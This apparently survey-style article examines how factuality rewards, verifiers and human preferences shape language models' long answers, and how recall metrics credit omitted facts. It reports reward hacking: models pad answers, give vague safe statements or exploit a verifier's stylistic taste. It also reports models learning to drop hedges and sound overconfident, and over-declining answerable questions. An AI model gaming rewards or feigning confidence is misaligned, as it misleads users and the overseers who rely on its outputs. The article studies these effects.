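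On SimpleQA, a set of much harder factual questions, Qwen knew very few of the answers and improved almost entirely by learning to decline. In the answer-only variant, its wrong answers fell from 70.6% to 5.0%, but its correct answers also fell, from 2.7% to 0.7%.

This caution depended on the prompt. In a separate test, the researchers included an explicit instruction to say "I don't know" in half of a model's training prompts, then removed it for the evaluation. The model's accuracy at recognising unanswerable questions fell to zero. A model trained to refuse may therefore stop refusing when a user words the request differently.

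### Two bonuses for detail

The researchers tried two other ways to keep answers informative. The first was a win-rate bonus, which was 1 if a judge model chose the new answer over the base model's for the information it contained. They instructed the judge to ignore accuracy.

This bonus barely changed the number of claims. The researchers suspect that the base model's long answers contained so many hallucinations that the judge kept choosing the shorter, more accurate ones. If so, the judge was not following its instructions, and the bonus rewarded the short answers it was meant to discourage.

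The second bonus was the number of claims in the new answer divided by the number in the base model's answer, up to a maximum of 1. It made answers longer late in training, but on all three long-form tests it produced the lowest accuracy of the methods compared.

The form of the reward probably explains this. The ratio counts every claim, whether or not the evidence supports it, and the all-or-nothing term falls to 0 at the first error. After one mistake, further mistakes don't lower the reward, and each extra claim still raises the ratio. On a difficult question, where the model is unlikely to write a flawless answer, it therefore gets the most reward by writing a long one. If the ratio counted only supported claims, false ones would no longer raise the reward, but a model could still fill its answer with obvious facts.

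The all-or-nothing term may not have caused the loss of detail. When the researchers trained with S/T instead, claim accuracy rose only marginally and the share of flawless answers changed little. This change affected their results less than adding a bonus for length did.

### Binary RAR

Two months earlier, *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) had reported a much better outcome from another all-or-nothing reward, the binary retrieval-augmented reward (Binary RAR). Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, who trained on smoothed precision, are a different group.

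A search component selects eight passages from web pages that the researchers collected in advance for each question. A verifier model then reads the passages and the whole answer together, without splitting the answer into claims. The reward is 0 if the verifier finds a contradiction between the passages and the answer, and 1 if it doesn't. Reading the answer once is two to four times faster than checking claims separately.

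The researchers trained Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-4B on real user requests that call for factual answers. For comparison, they trained the same models on a continuous reward, the share of claims that VeriScore labels supported. The table shows the hallucination rate, the share of claims that the evidence does not support, on biographies and on WildHallucinations. The WildHallucinations test covers people, places and other subjects, many of them obscure. The last column is the length-corrected score on AlpacaEval, where a judge model compares answers to everyday requests with a fixed set of reference answers.

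| Model | Reward | Hallucination rate, biographies | Hallucination rate, WildHallucinations | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | None | 76.2% | 47.6% | 54.7 |
| | Continuous | 51.7% | 29.5% | 42.2 |
| | Binary RAR | 45.8% | 29.2% | 53.9 |
| Qwen3-4B | None | 81.9% | 50.5% | 41.7 |
| | Continuous | 61.1% | 32.6% | 38.4 |
| | Binary RAR | 46.5% | 28.9% | 43.0 |

Qwen3-8B's average over the two hallucination tests fell from 61.9% to 37.5% with Binary RAR. The paper's introduction gives 76.2% and 45.8% as the long-form result, but those figures are for biographies alone.

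Binary RAR also kept nearly all the correct content. Claims per biography fell from 30.0 to 13.6, but correct claims fell only from 8.8 to 8.6. If the model had dropped claims at random, about four correct ones would have remained. Almost everything it cut was wrong, so it must have had some usable signal of which claims were doubtful.

The two rewards differ most on AlpacaEval, where Qwen3-8B's score fell by 1.4% with Binary RAR and by 22.8% with the continuous reward. Chen, Asai and colleagues attribute the larger fall to reward hacking. In their examples, the model trained on the continuous reward gives general statements that are hard to get wrong, while the Binary RAR model gives specific guidance.

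That contrast is much smaller for Qwen3-4B, whose score fell by about 8% with the continuous reward and rose by 3% with Binary RAR. The continuous reward also appears to measure only precision, whereas the version that Chen, Kulikov and colleagues proposed, as Amatya and colleagues describe it, adds terms for detail and relevance. The experiment therefore shows that rewarding precision alone can make answers worse, but it doesn't show that continuous rewards do so in general.

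The researchers tested other variations on the reward, and these help to separate its ingredients:

- Turning VeriScore into a yes-or-no reward, with a pass mark of 50% supported claims, still lowered the quality of answers. A binary reward is not enough if it tolerates many errors.
- Rewarding the share of claims that the evidence does not contradict led the model to write true but less relevant statements.
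- Asking the same verifier for a score from 0 to 10 led the model to exploit the verifier's taste for certain styles.

### Why the outcomes may differ

Both projects trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO and an all-or-nothing reward. The Peking University and Xiaomi models lost correct content in most tests, while Binary RAR reports almost no loss. The choice of test may explain part of the difference. Binary RAR's claim counts are for biographies, where most of the base model's claims were wrong, so the model could cut many claims without losing correct ones. On the same kind of question, one of the Peking University and Xiaomi variants increased its correct content. Binary RAR was not tested on LongFact, where the Peking University and Xiaomi team saw the heaviest losses for Qwen.

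The training designs also differ, most obviously in the KL penalty. Chen, Asai and colleagues kept it, with a strength β of 0.001 for the 8B model and 0.003 for the 4B model. To see what it does in principle, consider the answers that maximise the reward minus the penalty. The ideal probability of each answer is proportional to

(probability under the base model) × e^(reward/β)

With β at 0.001, a reward of 1 multiplies an answer's weight by e^1000, so answers with errors almost disappear. Flawless answers all receive the same factor, so they keep the proportions they had under the base model. The ideal result is the base model with its faulty answers removed. Training therefore does not shift weight from detailed flawless answers to short ones, as it would if the reward favoured brevity among correct answers.

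Short answers still become more common, because more of them are flawless. Suppose the base model writes long and short answers equally often, and 5% of the long ones and 50% of the short ones contain no errors. Once training removes the answers with errors, 91% of the rest are short. The KL penalty preserves the flawless long answers. Without it, a model that wrote only short flawless answers would score just as well. Even with the penalty, a precision reward strongly favors giving up detail for a slightly more precise answer. At the same β, it multiplies the probability of an answer with a precision of 0.95 by e^50 relative to one with 0.90.

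When the researchers tested different penalty strengths, the model wrote overly short, uninformative answers at 0.001 and its AlpacaEval win rate fell, while at 0.003 it stayed informative. This is direct evidence that a weak penalty allows the collapse. The formula doesn't fully explain the difference, since the ideal answers are nearly the same at both values, so the path that training takes must matter too. The result is also hard to reconcile with the use of 0.001 for the main 8B model, unless the test used the smaller model, which is unclear from the paper. Both values are far below the 0.04 used in *DeepSeekMath*.

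Early stopping is another difference. The Binary RAR team stopped training if the model's score dropped by more than 10% on any of its general benchmarks, including AlpacaEval, while the Peking University and Xiaomi team reports results after a fixed 140 steps. Binary RAR's small loss on AlpacaEval is therefore partly a result of its stopping rule. The rule can't explain the whole contrast, because the Binary RAR team also cut short its continuous-reward run, at 1,000 steps instead of the usual 2,000, and that run's score had still fallen by more than twice the 10% limit.

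The verifiers also apply different standards. *Enhancing Reliability* used a strict one, in which the judge marked a sentence unsupported unless it found a clear passage supporting it. Binary RAR is more lenient and passes an answer unless the evidence contradicts it. The difference is large when the reward is all-or-nothing. Song and colleagues found that 55% of claims were supported and 2.8% were contradicted. At those rates, an answer with ten independent claims would pass about once in 400 times under the strict standard and three times in four under the lenient one. A model trained under the strict standard therefore has to cut true claims that the source happens not to mention, while the lenient standard allows it to keep them.

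Leniency is risky because a false claim passes if the retrieved pages don't cover it, so a model could learn to invent details that are too obscure to check. That doesn't seem to have happened here, since hallucination rates still fell sharply in the final evaluation, which required support for each claim.

These explanations for the difference between the two projects remain untested. The experiment with β shows that the KL penalty matters within the Binary RAR setup, but nobody has added that penalty to the Peking University and Xiaomi training or swapped the two projects' verifiers. The projects also trained on different questions, and only one deliberately included unanswerable problems, which could explain some of the refusals.

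An outside attempt to train with Binary RAR produced neither the large gain nor the collapse. *Only Say What You Know* tested a new method on five models, using Binary RAR and a continuous VeriScore reward with terms for detail and relevance as baselines. Binary RAR changed average precision over five tests from 55.1% to 54.9% for Qwen3-4B and from 60.2% to 62.7% for Qwen3-8B. On biographies, where the original paper reports its biggest improvement, precision fell slightly for both models. Average recall against a fixed target also fell by two to three points.

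For Llama-3.1-8B, precision again hardly moved, but recall rose from 67.7% to 81.0%, so the model said more. It had an extra training stage to teach it to reason before answering, which may account for some of the increase. The researchers used their own training questions, so these runs are not a reproduction. The researchers also do not state how strong the KL penalty was, and a strong one could by itself explain why the Qwen models changed so little.

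## Do people prefer detailed, confident answers to accurate ones?

Factuality training can make a model's answers more accurate but lower its win rate, as Chen, Kulikov and colleagues found. A language model judged the answers in their experiment, and people may have different preferences.

Studies of human raters suggest that people often favour longer answers, mark down answers that express doubt, and miss many factual errors. These effects should be considered separately, because a rater who accepts a false date is making a mistake, while one who wants more detail may not be.

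### Longer answers

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) asked crowdworkers to score news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides from 1 to 5, by whatever standard they thought important. Scores rose with length until repetition became a problem, and then fell.

*Preferred, Not Safer* (Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues, 2026) found a similar tendency among clinicians. It analysed 26,804 blind comparisons in which at least 736 clinicians chose between two answers to a medical question, and the chosen answers were systematically longer. Neither study shows that people chose answers because of their length, since a longer answer may also contain more useful information.

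*Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) cites research in which people preferred short answers for simple tasks, and complex explanations only for events that called for them.

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained a reward model on each of three sets of preferences, then used each reward model to train a 7-billion-parameter Llama model. In the first set, WebGPT, human raters had chosen between answers. In Stack, a set of technical questions, the preferred answer was the one with more upvotes. In RLCD, a language model wrote both answers, under instructions that made one worse.

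To separate the effect of length from other improvements, the researchers sorted answers into bands 20 tokens wide (a token is a word or part of a word) and compared rewards before and after training within each band. They also trained models on a reward that depended only on how close an answer came to a target length. The win rates are against the model before reinforcement learning, with prompted OpenAI models judging in place of human raters.

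| Preference data | Tokens per answer, before | Tokens per answer, after | Share of reward gain not due to length | Win rate, learned reward | Win rate, length-only reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 100 | 230 | 2% | 58% | 56% |
| Stack | 203 | 257 | 53% | 58% | 59% |
| RLCD | 59 | 94 | 27% | 63% | 64% |

On WebGPT, almost all the gain in reward came from writing longer answers. Stack's answers were already close to the length limit, which probably explains why length mattered less there. On all three datasets, rewarding length alone worked about as well as using the reward model's scores.

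Even so, the simulated raters didn't always prefer longer answers. On WebGPT, Singhal and colleagues found that the model trained on length alone won 56% of comparisons with answers averaging 118 tokens. The longest of eight answers from the starting model averaged 141 tokens but won only 48%. Removing the KL penalty from the length-only training produced answers of 167 tokens, which won 53%. The researchers suggest that the penalty discourages repetitive text, so the model has to become more descriptive to write longer answers. Models trained on rubric rewards, which give credit for covering a checklist of points, have also produced long answers that lost to the base model's.

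The reward models seem to have exaggerated a slight bias toward longer answers in the preference data. The WebGPT reward model's scores had a correlation of 0.72 with length. When the researchers balanced the data by length, the correlation disappeared, but the reward model then predicted the preferred answer only 52.6% of the time, down from 61.5% and barely better than guessing. Either the raters' choices had little in common besides length, or length was the only pattern that a small reward model could find in noisy data.

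A length-controlled win rate is meant to remove the advantage longer answers have with judges. AlpacaEval's version estimates how often the judge would prefer a model's answers if they were as long as the reference answers. Qwen3-8B's score on this measure still fell sharply when Chen, Asai and colleagues trained it on the continuous reward, so brevity alone probably doesn't explain why the judge liked those answers less. But the correction adjusts for length in the same way whether the extra words are padding or useful detail. If factuality training shortens answers by removing correct information, a length-controlled win rate may understate the loss.

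### Confident wording

Hosking and colleagues also tested the effect of tone by instructing five language models to answer authoritatively in some cases and cautiously in others. Separate groups of crowdworkers rated the answers for quality and assertiveness. The two ratings correlated at 0.68, and the cautious answers got the lowest quality scores. The correlation doesn't show whether assertiveness raises quality ratings, because good answers may simply sound more assertive.

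Raters may penalize expressions of doubt more than they reward expressions of certainty. *Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) examined the preference datasets behind a public reward model, most of which record human choices. Expressions of certainty, such as "I'm sure", were slightly more common in rejected texts than in chosen ones (2.95% against 2.72%), and so were expressions of doubt (5.02% against 4.47%). In direct comparisons, texts that expressed doubt won 9% less often than plain texts and 8% less often than texts that expressed certainty. These differences are small, and the doubtful texts may have been worse in other ways, since a writer who hedges often knows less.

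The reward model trained on this data had a much stronger bias than the raters did. Zhou and colleagues gave it questions about capital cities, each followed by the opening words of an answer. Plain openings such as "It's" scored 4.03 on average, emphatic ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86. Under the usual formula for reward models, the gap of 5.89 between plain and hedged openings implies a person would choose the plain one more than 99% of the time. The comparison with the raters is rough, because they were choosing between complete texts that differed in many ways. Still, a model trained on this reward would quickly learn to drop its hedges.

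Early GPT and Llama 2 models fit this account. Before RLHF, their outputs contained more expressions of doubt than of certainty, and afterwards the reverse was true. These models are from 2023 or earlier, so they show how the bias could arise, not how current models behave.

Dropping hedges matters because hedges affect whether people rely on an answer. Zhou and colleagues showed 25 people difficult questions about capital cities, along with the first words of an AI's answer, and asked whether they would rely on it or look the answer up. People treated plain openings as confident ones, relying on both plain and emphatic openings nearly 90% of the time. After a hedge, they chose to look the answer up about 90% of the time.

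In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) ran a similar test with bilingual speakers and found a high risk of overreliance in all five languages they studied. However, participants were more likely to rely on a hedged answer in Japanese, where hedging is more common, than in English.

### Errors that raters miss

The tone experiment by Hosking and colleagues suggests that raters miss most factual errors, which makes a preference for confident wording more harmful. A separate group of crowdworkers marked factual errors in the answers, with instructions to check the facts on Wikipedia or Google. The researchers then checked a subset themselves. The table shows the share of answers in which the crowdworkers and the researchers each found a factual error, excluding refusals.

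| Instruction to the model | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Answer cautiously | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Answer authoritatively | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The researchers found the most errors in the authoritative answers, but the crowdworkers found the fewest there. The researchers found errors in 14 of 57 authoritative answers (24.6%) and 6 of 48 cautious ones, which is too few to establish that the authoritative answers contained more errors. The researchers were also not neutral, because they were testing their own hypothesis. But the gap between their 24.6% and the crowdworkers' 2.2% for authoritative answers is far too large to be chance.

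The cautious answers also tended to be shorter and make fewer claims that could be wrong, which may partly explain any advantage they had in accuracy.

Raters may let their general impression of an answer affect how they judge its facts. As an attention check, Hosking and colleagues paired some answers with the wrong request. This made the answers irrelevant but no less true, yet the crowdworkers marked more factual errors in them.

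Longer explanations can create the same kind of misplaced trust. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, asked 179 people to estimate the probability that a model's answer was correct. The answers came with a long explanation, a short one or none. Long explanations typically had 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and short ones 24 to 34.

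Participants were more confident in answers with short explanations than in those with none, and most confident when the explanations were long. But longer explanations didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Between a random correct answer and a random incorrect one, they had more confidence in the correct one 54% of the time with long explanations and 57% with none. Guessing would give 50%. The models' own probabilities were higher for the correct answer 75% to 78% of the time. Most participants had no expertise in the subjects, so they were much like a user asking about something unfamiliar.

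A small experiment suggests that people may catch errors more often in medium-length answers than in short or long ones. In *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked 24 professionals to judge 15 answers that GPT-5 had written to reasoning problems. The answers ranged from 42 to 150 words, and seven contained planted errors. The estimated chance of catching an error was 25% in short answers, 54% in medium ones and 31% in long ones.

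The advantage of medium length is uncertain. The confidence interval for medium answers runs from 36% to 71%, and each of the three lengths had only two or three of the seven wrong answers, so the result could depend on particular questions. The overall rate of missed errors is more informative. Even at the best length, participants missed nearly half of the errors, though they could have caught them without outside knowledge because the researchers had changed only the final conclusion and left the reasoning intact.

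*Plausibility as Failure* (2025) likewise concludes that evaluators recognise fewer errors as answers become more fluent and plausible. People aren't entirely credulous, though. In *Confirmation bias* (2025), participants who judged questions with a language model's help moved less toward the model's guess when that guess was wrong.

### How preference becomes a training incentive

When developers train a model on human choices, an error lowers the reward only if raters notice it and care about it. The point-counting reward can show how much this matters. Suppose an extra claim earns one point if the rater accepts it and loses c points if the rater recognises it as false. If the claim is true with probability p, and the rater catches a false claim with probability q, then adding it changes the expected score by

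1 − (1 − p) × q × (1 + c)

With a penalty of 3, a rater who catches only half the errors lowers the confidence threshold for adding a claim from 75% to 50%. If the rater catches fewer than a quarter, adding even a claim that is certain to be false raises the expected score.

In Hosking and colleagues' experiment, crowdworkers flagged errors in authoritative answers at about one-eleventh the researchers' rate. If raters caught individual false claims that rarely, the penalty would have to exceed ten points before a claim that was certain to be false lowered the expected score. For cautious answers, the crowdworkers' rate was more than half the researchers'. Hedging may therefore lower a model's score both because raters dislike it and because it prompts them to look for errors.

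Even when raters notice an error, they may penalize it only slightly. In a separate test on 900 texts, Hosking and colleagues compared the errors that one group of crowdworkers marked with the overall scores that another group gave. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the score most, and a factual error lowered it much less. Training a model on such scores therefore rewards guessing more than declining to answer.

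This incentive is the opposite of the one created by rewarding factual precision, which discourages any claim less certain than the average. Some evidence suggests that it affected real models, though the researchers call this evidence preliminary. Llama 2 13B Chat, which Meta trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than the other models in the tone experiment at the same level of rated quality. Cohere's Command 52B sounded less assertive at the same quality, so good ratings don't require an assertive tone. However, the two models differed in more than their use of human feedback.

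### Raters with expertise or a checklist

Experts may be harder to mislead. In 5,164 of the medical comparisons, the clinicians chose the answer they preferred and also scored both answers for accuracy on a scale from −2 to +2. They preferred the answer they rated less accurate only 2.1% of the time. They preferred the one they rated more accurate in about 61% of cases, and gave both answers the same score in the remaining 37%.

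Elhassan and colleagues count the ties and contradictions together and report that in 39% of the votes, the preferred answer was not the more accurate one. They conclude that preference is a poor proxy for safety. But when two answers are equally accurate, a clinician has to choose on some other basis, and clarity or completeness is a sensible one. The low rate of contradictions suggests that these experts seldom knowingly chose a less accurate answer.

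There are two reasons to be cautious about that figure. First, the same clinician gave both the score and the vote, so a good first impression could have raised both. Second, when the researchers compared whole models instead of individual votes, the models clinicians preferred tended to have higher accuracy scores among short answers (correlation 0.62) but not among long ones (0.01). Clinicians also gave failing accuracy scores to about 50% of long answers, compared with 24% of short ones. Length may not be the cause of these differences, because the long answers may have involved harder cases and the models did not all answer the same questions.

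A checklist can also change what raters reward. In the study by Hosking and colleagues, some crowdworkers looked for specific errors before giving an overall score, and their scores depended more on those errors than did the scores of crowdworkers who only rated quality. Asking raters to check facts should therefore lower the scores they give to answers with false claims, although the earlier table shows that raters can miss errors even when told to check for them.

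People can also misjudge claims when they are given evidence. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), people assessed claims using retrieved passages or a model's explanations. Even when their verdicts were wrong, their average confidence was above 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1.

### When a wish for detail is reasonable

Wanting detail is reasonable when it helps with the task and would still be welcome after someone had checked it. A patient asking about a medicine may need to know its interactions as well as the dose, and an answer that leaves them out is worse even if every claim is correct. The preference becomes a bias when extra words raise a reader's opinion of an answer without telling them anything useful, as long explanations did for participants in the study by Steyvers and colleagues.

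Preference data usually doesn't separate the appeal of detail and confidence from that of accuracy. Elhassan and colleagues found that length, clarity and completeness together predicted clinicians' choices slightly better than accuracy and harmlessness did (0.588 versus 0.551 on a measure of statistical fit). They call the first three surface features, but completeness helps make a medical answer useful, so the result doesn't isolate a bias toward length.

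To test whether raters need the detail or are just biased toward it, a study could show them the same pair of answers twice, adding a reliable verdict on each claim the second time. Raters who still chose the longer answer would presumably want the detail, while those who switched would have been relying on claims they wrongly believed. None of the studies above included this test.

A preference for confident wording can be reasonable too, if the confidence is reliable. In another experiment, Zhou and colleagues had people decide whether to rely on an AI's answers over 50 rounds, with feedback after each one. When the AI sounded confident only when it was right, participants learnt the pattern within about 20 rounds and then relied on 99% of its confident answers and about 1% of its hedged ones.

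For a second group, the AI gave five confident wrong answers during the first 20 rounds and then became reliable. They then made the right decision 86% of the time. A third group instead saw five correct answers with needless hedges, and made the right decision 98% of the time once the AI became reliable. False confidence therefore did more lasting damage than needless doubt. A rater who scores a single answer and never learns whether it was right can't discover this difference.

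## How can a metric credit what an answer should have said?

Readers are sometimes right to prefer the longer of two answers, because the shorter one left out something they needed. Factual precision does not penalize that omission. Recall does, but computing it requires a list of the facts the answer should have included.

The list of facts an answer should include is short for "How many planets are in the solar system?" For "Tell me about George Washington", it could hold ten facts or a thousand, and two careful people would write different lists. Some metrics avoid needing a list by setting a target number of claims. Others build one from people's judgements, other answers or retrieved documents.

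### Essential and optional facts

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) faced this problem when it evaluated systems that answered questions such as "What is mold?" with fragments of news articles. Voorhees's *Evaluating Answers to Definition Questions* describes the pilot for a method that NIST adopted in 2003 at its Text Retrieval Conference (TREC). A human assessor read all the systems' answers and listed facts, called nuggets, about the subject. The assessor then marked some nuggets as vital, meaning that a good definition must include them.

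The assessor listed six facts for the question "Who is Christopher Reeve?" His acting career, accident, and treatment were vital, and the other three, such as his autobiography, were optional. One system's answer contained two vital facts and one optional fact. Recall counts only vital facts, so the answer's recall was 2/3.

Precision was harder to measure, because assessors found it unworkable to count every fact in an answer. Voorhees asks how many facts there are in "stars on Sunday in ABC's remake of 'Rear Window'". But recall alone would give a perfect score to a system that returned the entire news collection. NIST therefore used length as a rough substitute for precision. An answer is allowed 100 characters, not counting spaces, for each listed fact it contains, whether vital or optional. An answer within its allowance has a precision of 1, and a longer one has a precision of allowance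 ÷ length.

An optional fact thus offsets the length it adds but doesn't raise recall, while filler adds length without offsetting it. Rewards that count claims lack this useful property. But the metric penalizes a false statement no more than an irrelevant one of the same length. That was tolerable when systems copied from news articles, but it would not be for a model that can invent facts.

The final score combines precision P and recall R:

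F = (β² + 1) × P × R ÷ (β² × P + R)

The constant β sets the weight on recall. The pilot and TREC 2003 used 5, which Voorhees calls arbitrary, and the 2004 and 2005 evaluations used 3. Because the formula squares β, a value of 5 gives recall 25 times the weight of precision in the average. The Reeve answer was within its 300-character allowance, so it scores 0.675. At 600 characters it would still score 0.658. An answer with all three vital facts would score 0.867 even at five times its allowance.

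The top-ranked system depended on β, which sets the weight on recall. With β at 5, the best of the pilot's eight systems averaged 936 characters per answer, and a terse system that averaged 165 came fourth. With less weight on recall, the terse system came first.

The split between vital and optional facts also made the scores erratic, because an answer with no vital facts scores 0. Lin and Demner-Fushman (2006), in *Will Pyramids Built of Nuggets Topple Over?*, give the example of the F-16 fighter. The only vital fact was that the first ones were built in 1974, so a good account of the aircraft that omitted this date scored 0. The median score was 0 on 22 of the 50 questions in 2003, 41 of 64 in 2004 and 44 of 75 in 2005. Voorhees reports in *Overview of the TREC 2004 Question Answering Track* that with 50 questions, two systems' scores had to differ by 0.1 before the evaluators could be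 95% confident that the difference was real. Few of the 2003 systems were that far apart.

### F1@K

Wei and colleagues, who developed SAFE in 2024, replaced the list with a number. In their metric, F1@K, an answer has full recall once it contains K supported claims, whatever those claims are about. Song and colleagues use the same metric in VeriScore:

P = S/T

R = S/K, up to a maximum of 1

F1@K = 2 × P × R ÷ (P + R)

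An answer with no supported claims scores 0. Until S reaches K, the formula simplifies to

F1@K = 2S/(T + K)

This is twice the smoothed precision S/(T + 1) that Chen and colleagues used as a reward, except that K replaces the 1. In effect, it adds K unsupported claims to every answer instead of one, so it penalizes short answers much more.

Now add a claim that the verifier will support with probability p. If F is the current score, the expected change is

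(2p + 2S)/(T + K + 1) − 2S/(T + K) = (2p − F)/(T + K + 1)

The claim raises the expected score whenever p is greater than F/2. Since F can't exceed 1, any claim that is more likely right than wrong raises the expected score until the answer has K supported claims. If the metric were precision alone, p would have to exceed the answer's current precision.

Once an answer has K supported claims, recall stays at 1 and only precision can change the score. Suppose K is 20 and an answer has 19 supported claims out of 24. Adding another claim raises the expected score only if the claim has more than a 43% chance of being supported. If it is supported, the claim after that needs a chance above about 80%, which is the answer's new precision. A model that could track its number of supported claims would therefore include uncertain claims until it reached K, then add only claims it was much more confident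 in.

The choice of K can change which of two answers scores higher. The table shows the scores of a short answer without errors and a long answer with ten unsupported claims.

| Answer | Supported claims | All claims | F1@5 | F1@20 | F1@60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 5 | 5 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.15 |
| Long | 30 | 40 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.60 |

When K is 5, both answers have full recall, and the short one scores higher because it is more precise. The long answer scores higher at any K of 7 or more.

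A large K also encourages guessing. If K is 6, the model with six possible claims about the chemist should make all of them, including the date of death, which had only a 40% chance of being right. If K is 3, it should stop after three, assuming the claims are independent.

F1@K gives precision and recall equal weight. With TREC's weighting, the minimum probability of being true that makes a claim worth adding would fall from F/2 to F/(1 + β²). At a β of 5, a claim with a 4% chance of being true would always be worth adding while the answer was below its target number of claims. This weighting suited systems that copied from newspapers, but it would encourage a model writing from memory to add claims that are very likely false.

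### Where K comes from

Song and colleagues set K separately for each domain, at the median number of claims that the extractor finds across all the models' answers, so false claims can raise the target. *Only Say What You Know* uses the median number of *supported* claims instead. Suppose the typical answer in some domain makes 46 claims and 23 of them are supported. That answer scores 0.50 with K at 46 and 0.67 with K at 23. Scores from *Only Say What You Know* are therefore not directly comparable with the original VeriScore results.

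Under either rule, K measures how much models usually write, which may be too much or too little. If researchers add several verbose models to a comparison, the median rises and the other models' scores fall. Using one K per domain also sets the same target for a question that needs two facts as for one that needs fifty.

Chen and colleagues reject this kind of recall because it divides by a "semi-arbitrary constant", and report S, the number of supported claims, instead. Their objection that recall could exceed 1 doesn't apply to VeriScore, whose formula caps it, but their main objection does. S is easier to interpret and doesn't depend on which other models were in the comparison. However, S doesn't account for how many claims a question calls for, so an answer with 100 supported claims scores higher than one with 10 even when 5 would have been enough.

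Neither S nor F1@K depends on what the claims say. If the extractor fails to merge repetitions, an answer that states "Biden is a human" twenty times scores a perfect 1 on F1@20, while stating it once scores 0.10. Plain precision scores both answers the same, so F1@K creates a stronger incentive to pad with repetition. Only a list of particular facts can show whether an answer contains what the reader needed. Developers have since tried both F1@K and such lists as training rewards.

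### Lists made from other answers

*VeriFact* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces FactRBench, a test with a list of reference facts for each of its 1,096 questions. A language model judges which of these facts an answer supports, and each fact counts equally toward recall.

The lists come from two sources. For 649 real requests to chatbots, four large models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3.1-405B) wrote answers, and the researchers kept every claim that web evidence supported. The other 447 questions came from Reddit forums on science, history, engineering and economics. Each had at least two long, highly rated human answers, which supplied the facts. The researchers removed questions with too many legitimate answers, such as a request for the ten best restaurants in Tokyo, because no list could be complete.

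VeriFact, the extraction method behind these lists, tries to fix claims that lose their meaning when taken out of their paragraph. For example, SAFE extracted the claim that the price of gold could drop by 20–50% or more, but left out the answer's condition that demand for gold jewellery had disappeared. VeriFact uses three language models to look for such gaps, then rewrites the claim or adds the missing link. When people repaired incomplete claims by hand, the verdict changed for 25% of them, and far fewer were judged supported. Missing context can therefore inflate precision as well as make a reference list less reliable.

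Recall captures omissions that precision misses. In one example, Llama 3.1-70B was asked why English was not the official language of the United States. It replied that English was the most widely used language but had no official federal status. Every claim was correct, so precision was 100%, but the answer only restated the premise. Recall was 34% because the reference facts included the reasons, such as concern about discrimination, which the answer left out.

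The table gives average scores for five of the twelve models that Liu and colleagues tested.

| Model | Precision, chatbot requests | Recall, list from models | Precision, Reddit questions | Recall, list from people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85.1% | 77.1% | 80.7% | 16.5% |
| Mistral-123B | 85.2% | 67.3% | 77.9% | 16.6% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 85.1% | 62.8% | 79.4% | 16.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 77.8% | 52.0% | 70.7% | 12.8% |
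| Llama 3.1-8B | 68.3% | 54.3% | 55.4% | 12.7% |

The top three models have nearly the same precision on the chatbot requests, but their recall differs by up to 14 points. GPT-4o's advantage in recall disappears on the Reddit questions.

Part of GPT-4o's lead is an artefact, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge, because it helped write the list of facts. If its own answer supplied a quarter of those facts and the researchers then scored that answer, its recall on the other three quarters would be about 70%, close to Mistral-123B's.

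But this can't explain the gap between the two kinds of list. The Mistral and Qwen models wrote none of the reference answers, and their recall still falls by a factor of about four when people wrote the list. Liu and colleagues suggest that human answers are more diverse. The questions also differ, but harder questions are unlikely to be the main reason, because the larger models' precision falls by only a few points.

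The model-written lists also seem to contain many repetitions. The four reference answers supplied about 71 facts each, or roughly 285 in total. GPT-4o makes about 84 claims per answer, which could hardly cover 77% of those facts if they were all distinct. If the lists kept duplicates, a fact that all four models mentioned counts four times as much as a fact that only one mentioned. High recall would then partly mean that an answer resembles what other models say.

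On a list of 285 facts, leaving one out lowers recall by only about a third of a percentage point, whether that fact answers the question or is a minor detail.

### Weights for importance

Jafari, Allan and Iyyer (2026), in *Beyond Precision*, try to make important omissions cost more. They retrieve documents about the question, from Wikipedia for biographies and from Google for general factual requests. A language model then extracts facts from the documents, and the researchers merge near-duplicates. Next, a model rates each fact from 1 to 5 for relevance to the question and for salience, which is how central it is to the topic. After rescaling both ratings to run from 0 to 1, they add them to get the fact's weight:

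weight = (relevance − 1)/4 + (salience − 1)/4

Weighted recall is the total weight of the facts an answer covers divided by the total weight of all listed facts. Suppose a list for Marie Curie has four facts: her discovery of radium (rated 5 and 5), her Nobel Prizes (5 and 5), her birth in Warsaw (4 and 3) and her sister's profession (2 and 1). Their weights are 2, 2, 1.25 and 0.25. An answer that covers only the first two facts has a weighted recall of 0.73, and one that covers only the last two has 0.27, although both cover half the list.

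The relevance and salience ratings overlap because the instructions to the rating model define salience as importance for answering the question, which is close to the definition of relevance. Jafari and colleagues also don't compare the model's ratings with human ratings.

They tested six models, most of them small. Their main results give recall without the weights. The table shows results for two of the models on biographies, LongFact, and LongForm, a broader set of writing requests.

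| Model | Test | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | Biographies | 13.3% | 9.1% |
| | LongFact | 38.6% | 42.6% |
| | LongForm | 33.4% | 7.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | Biographies | 14.1% | 10.9% |
| | LongFact | 28.6% | 44.4% |
| | LongForm | 24.5% | 8.3% |

Jafari and colleagues conclude that models do much better on precision than on recall. But in their LongFact results, three of the six models, including both models in the table, do better on recall.

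The absolute precision scores are also implausibly low. Other evaluations found that 85% to 90% of small models' claims on LongFact were correct before any factuality training, while no model here exceeds 39%. Most of the rejected claims did not appear in the retrieved documents, and few contradicted them. The most likely explanation is that the researchers retrieved too little evidence, which makes precision look worse than it is.

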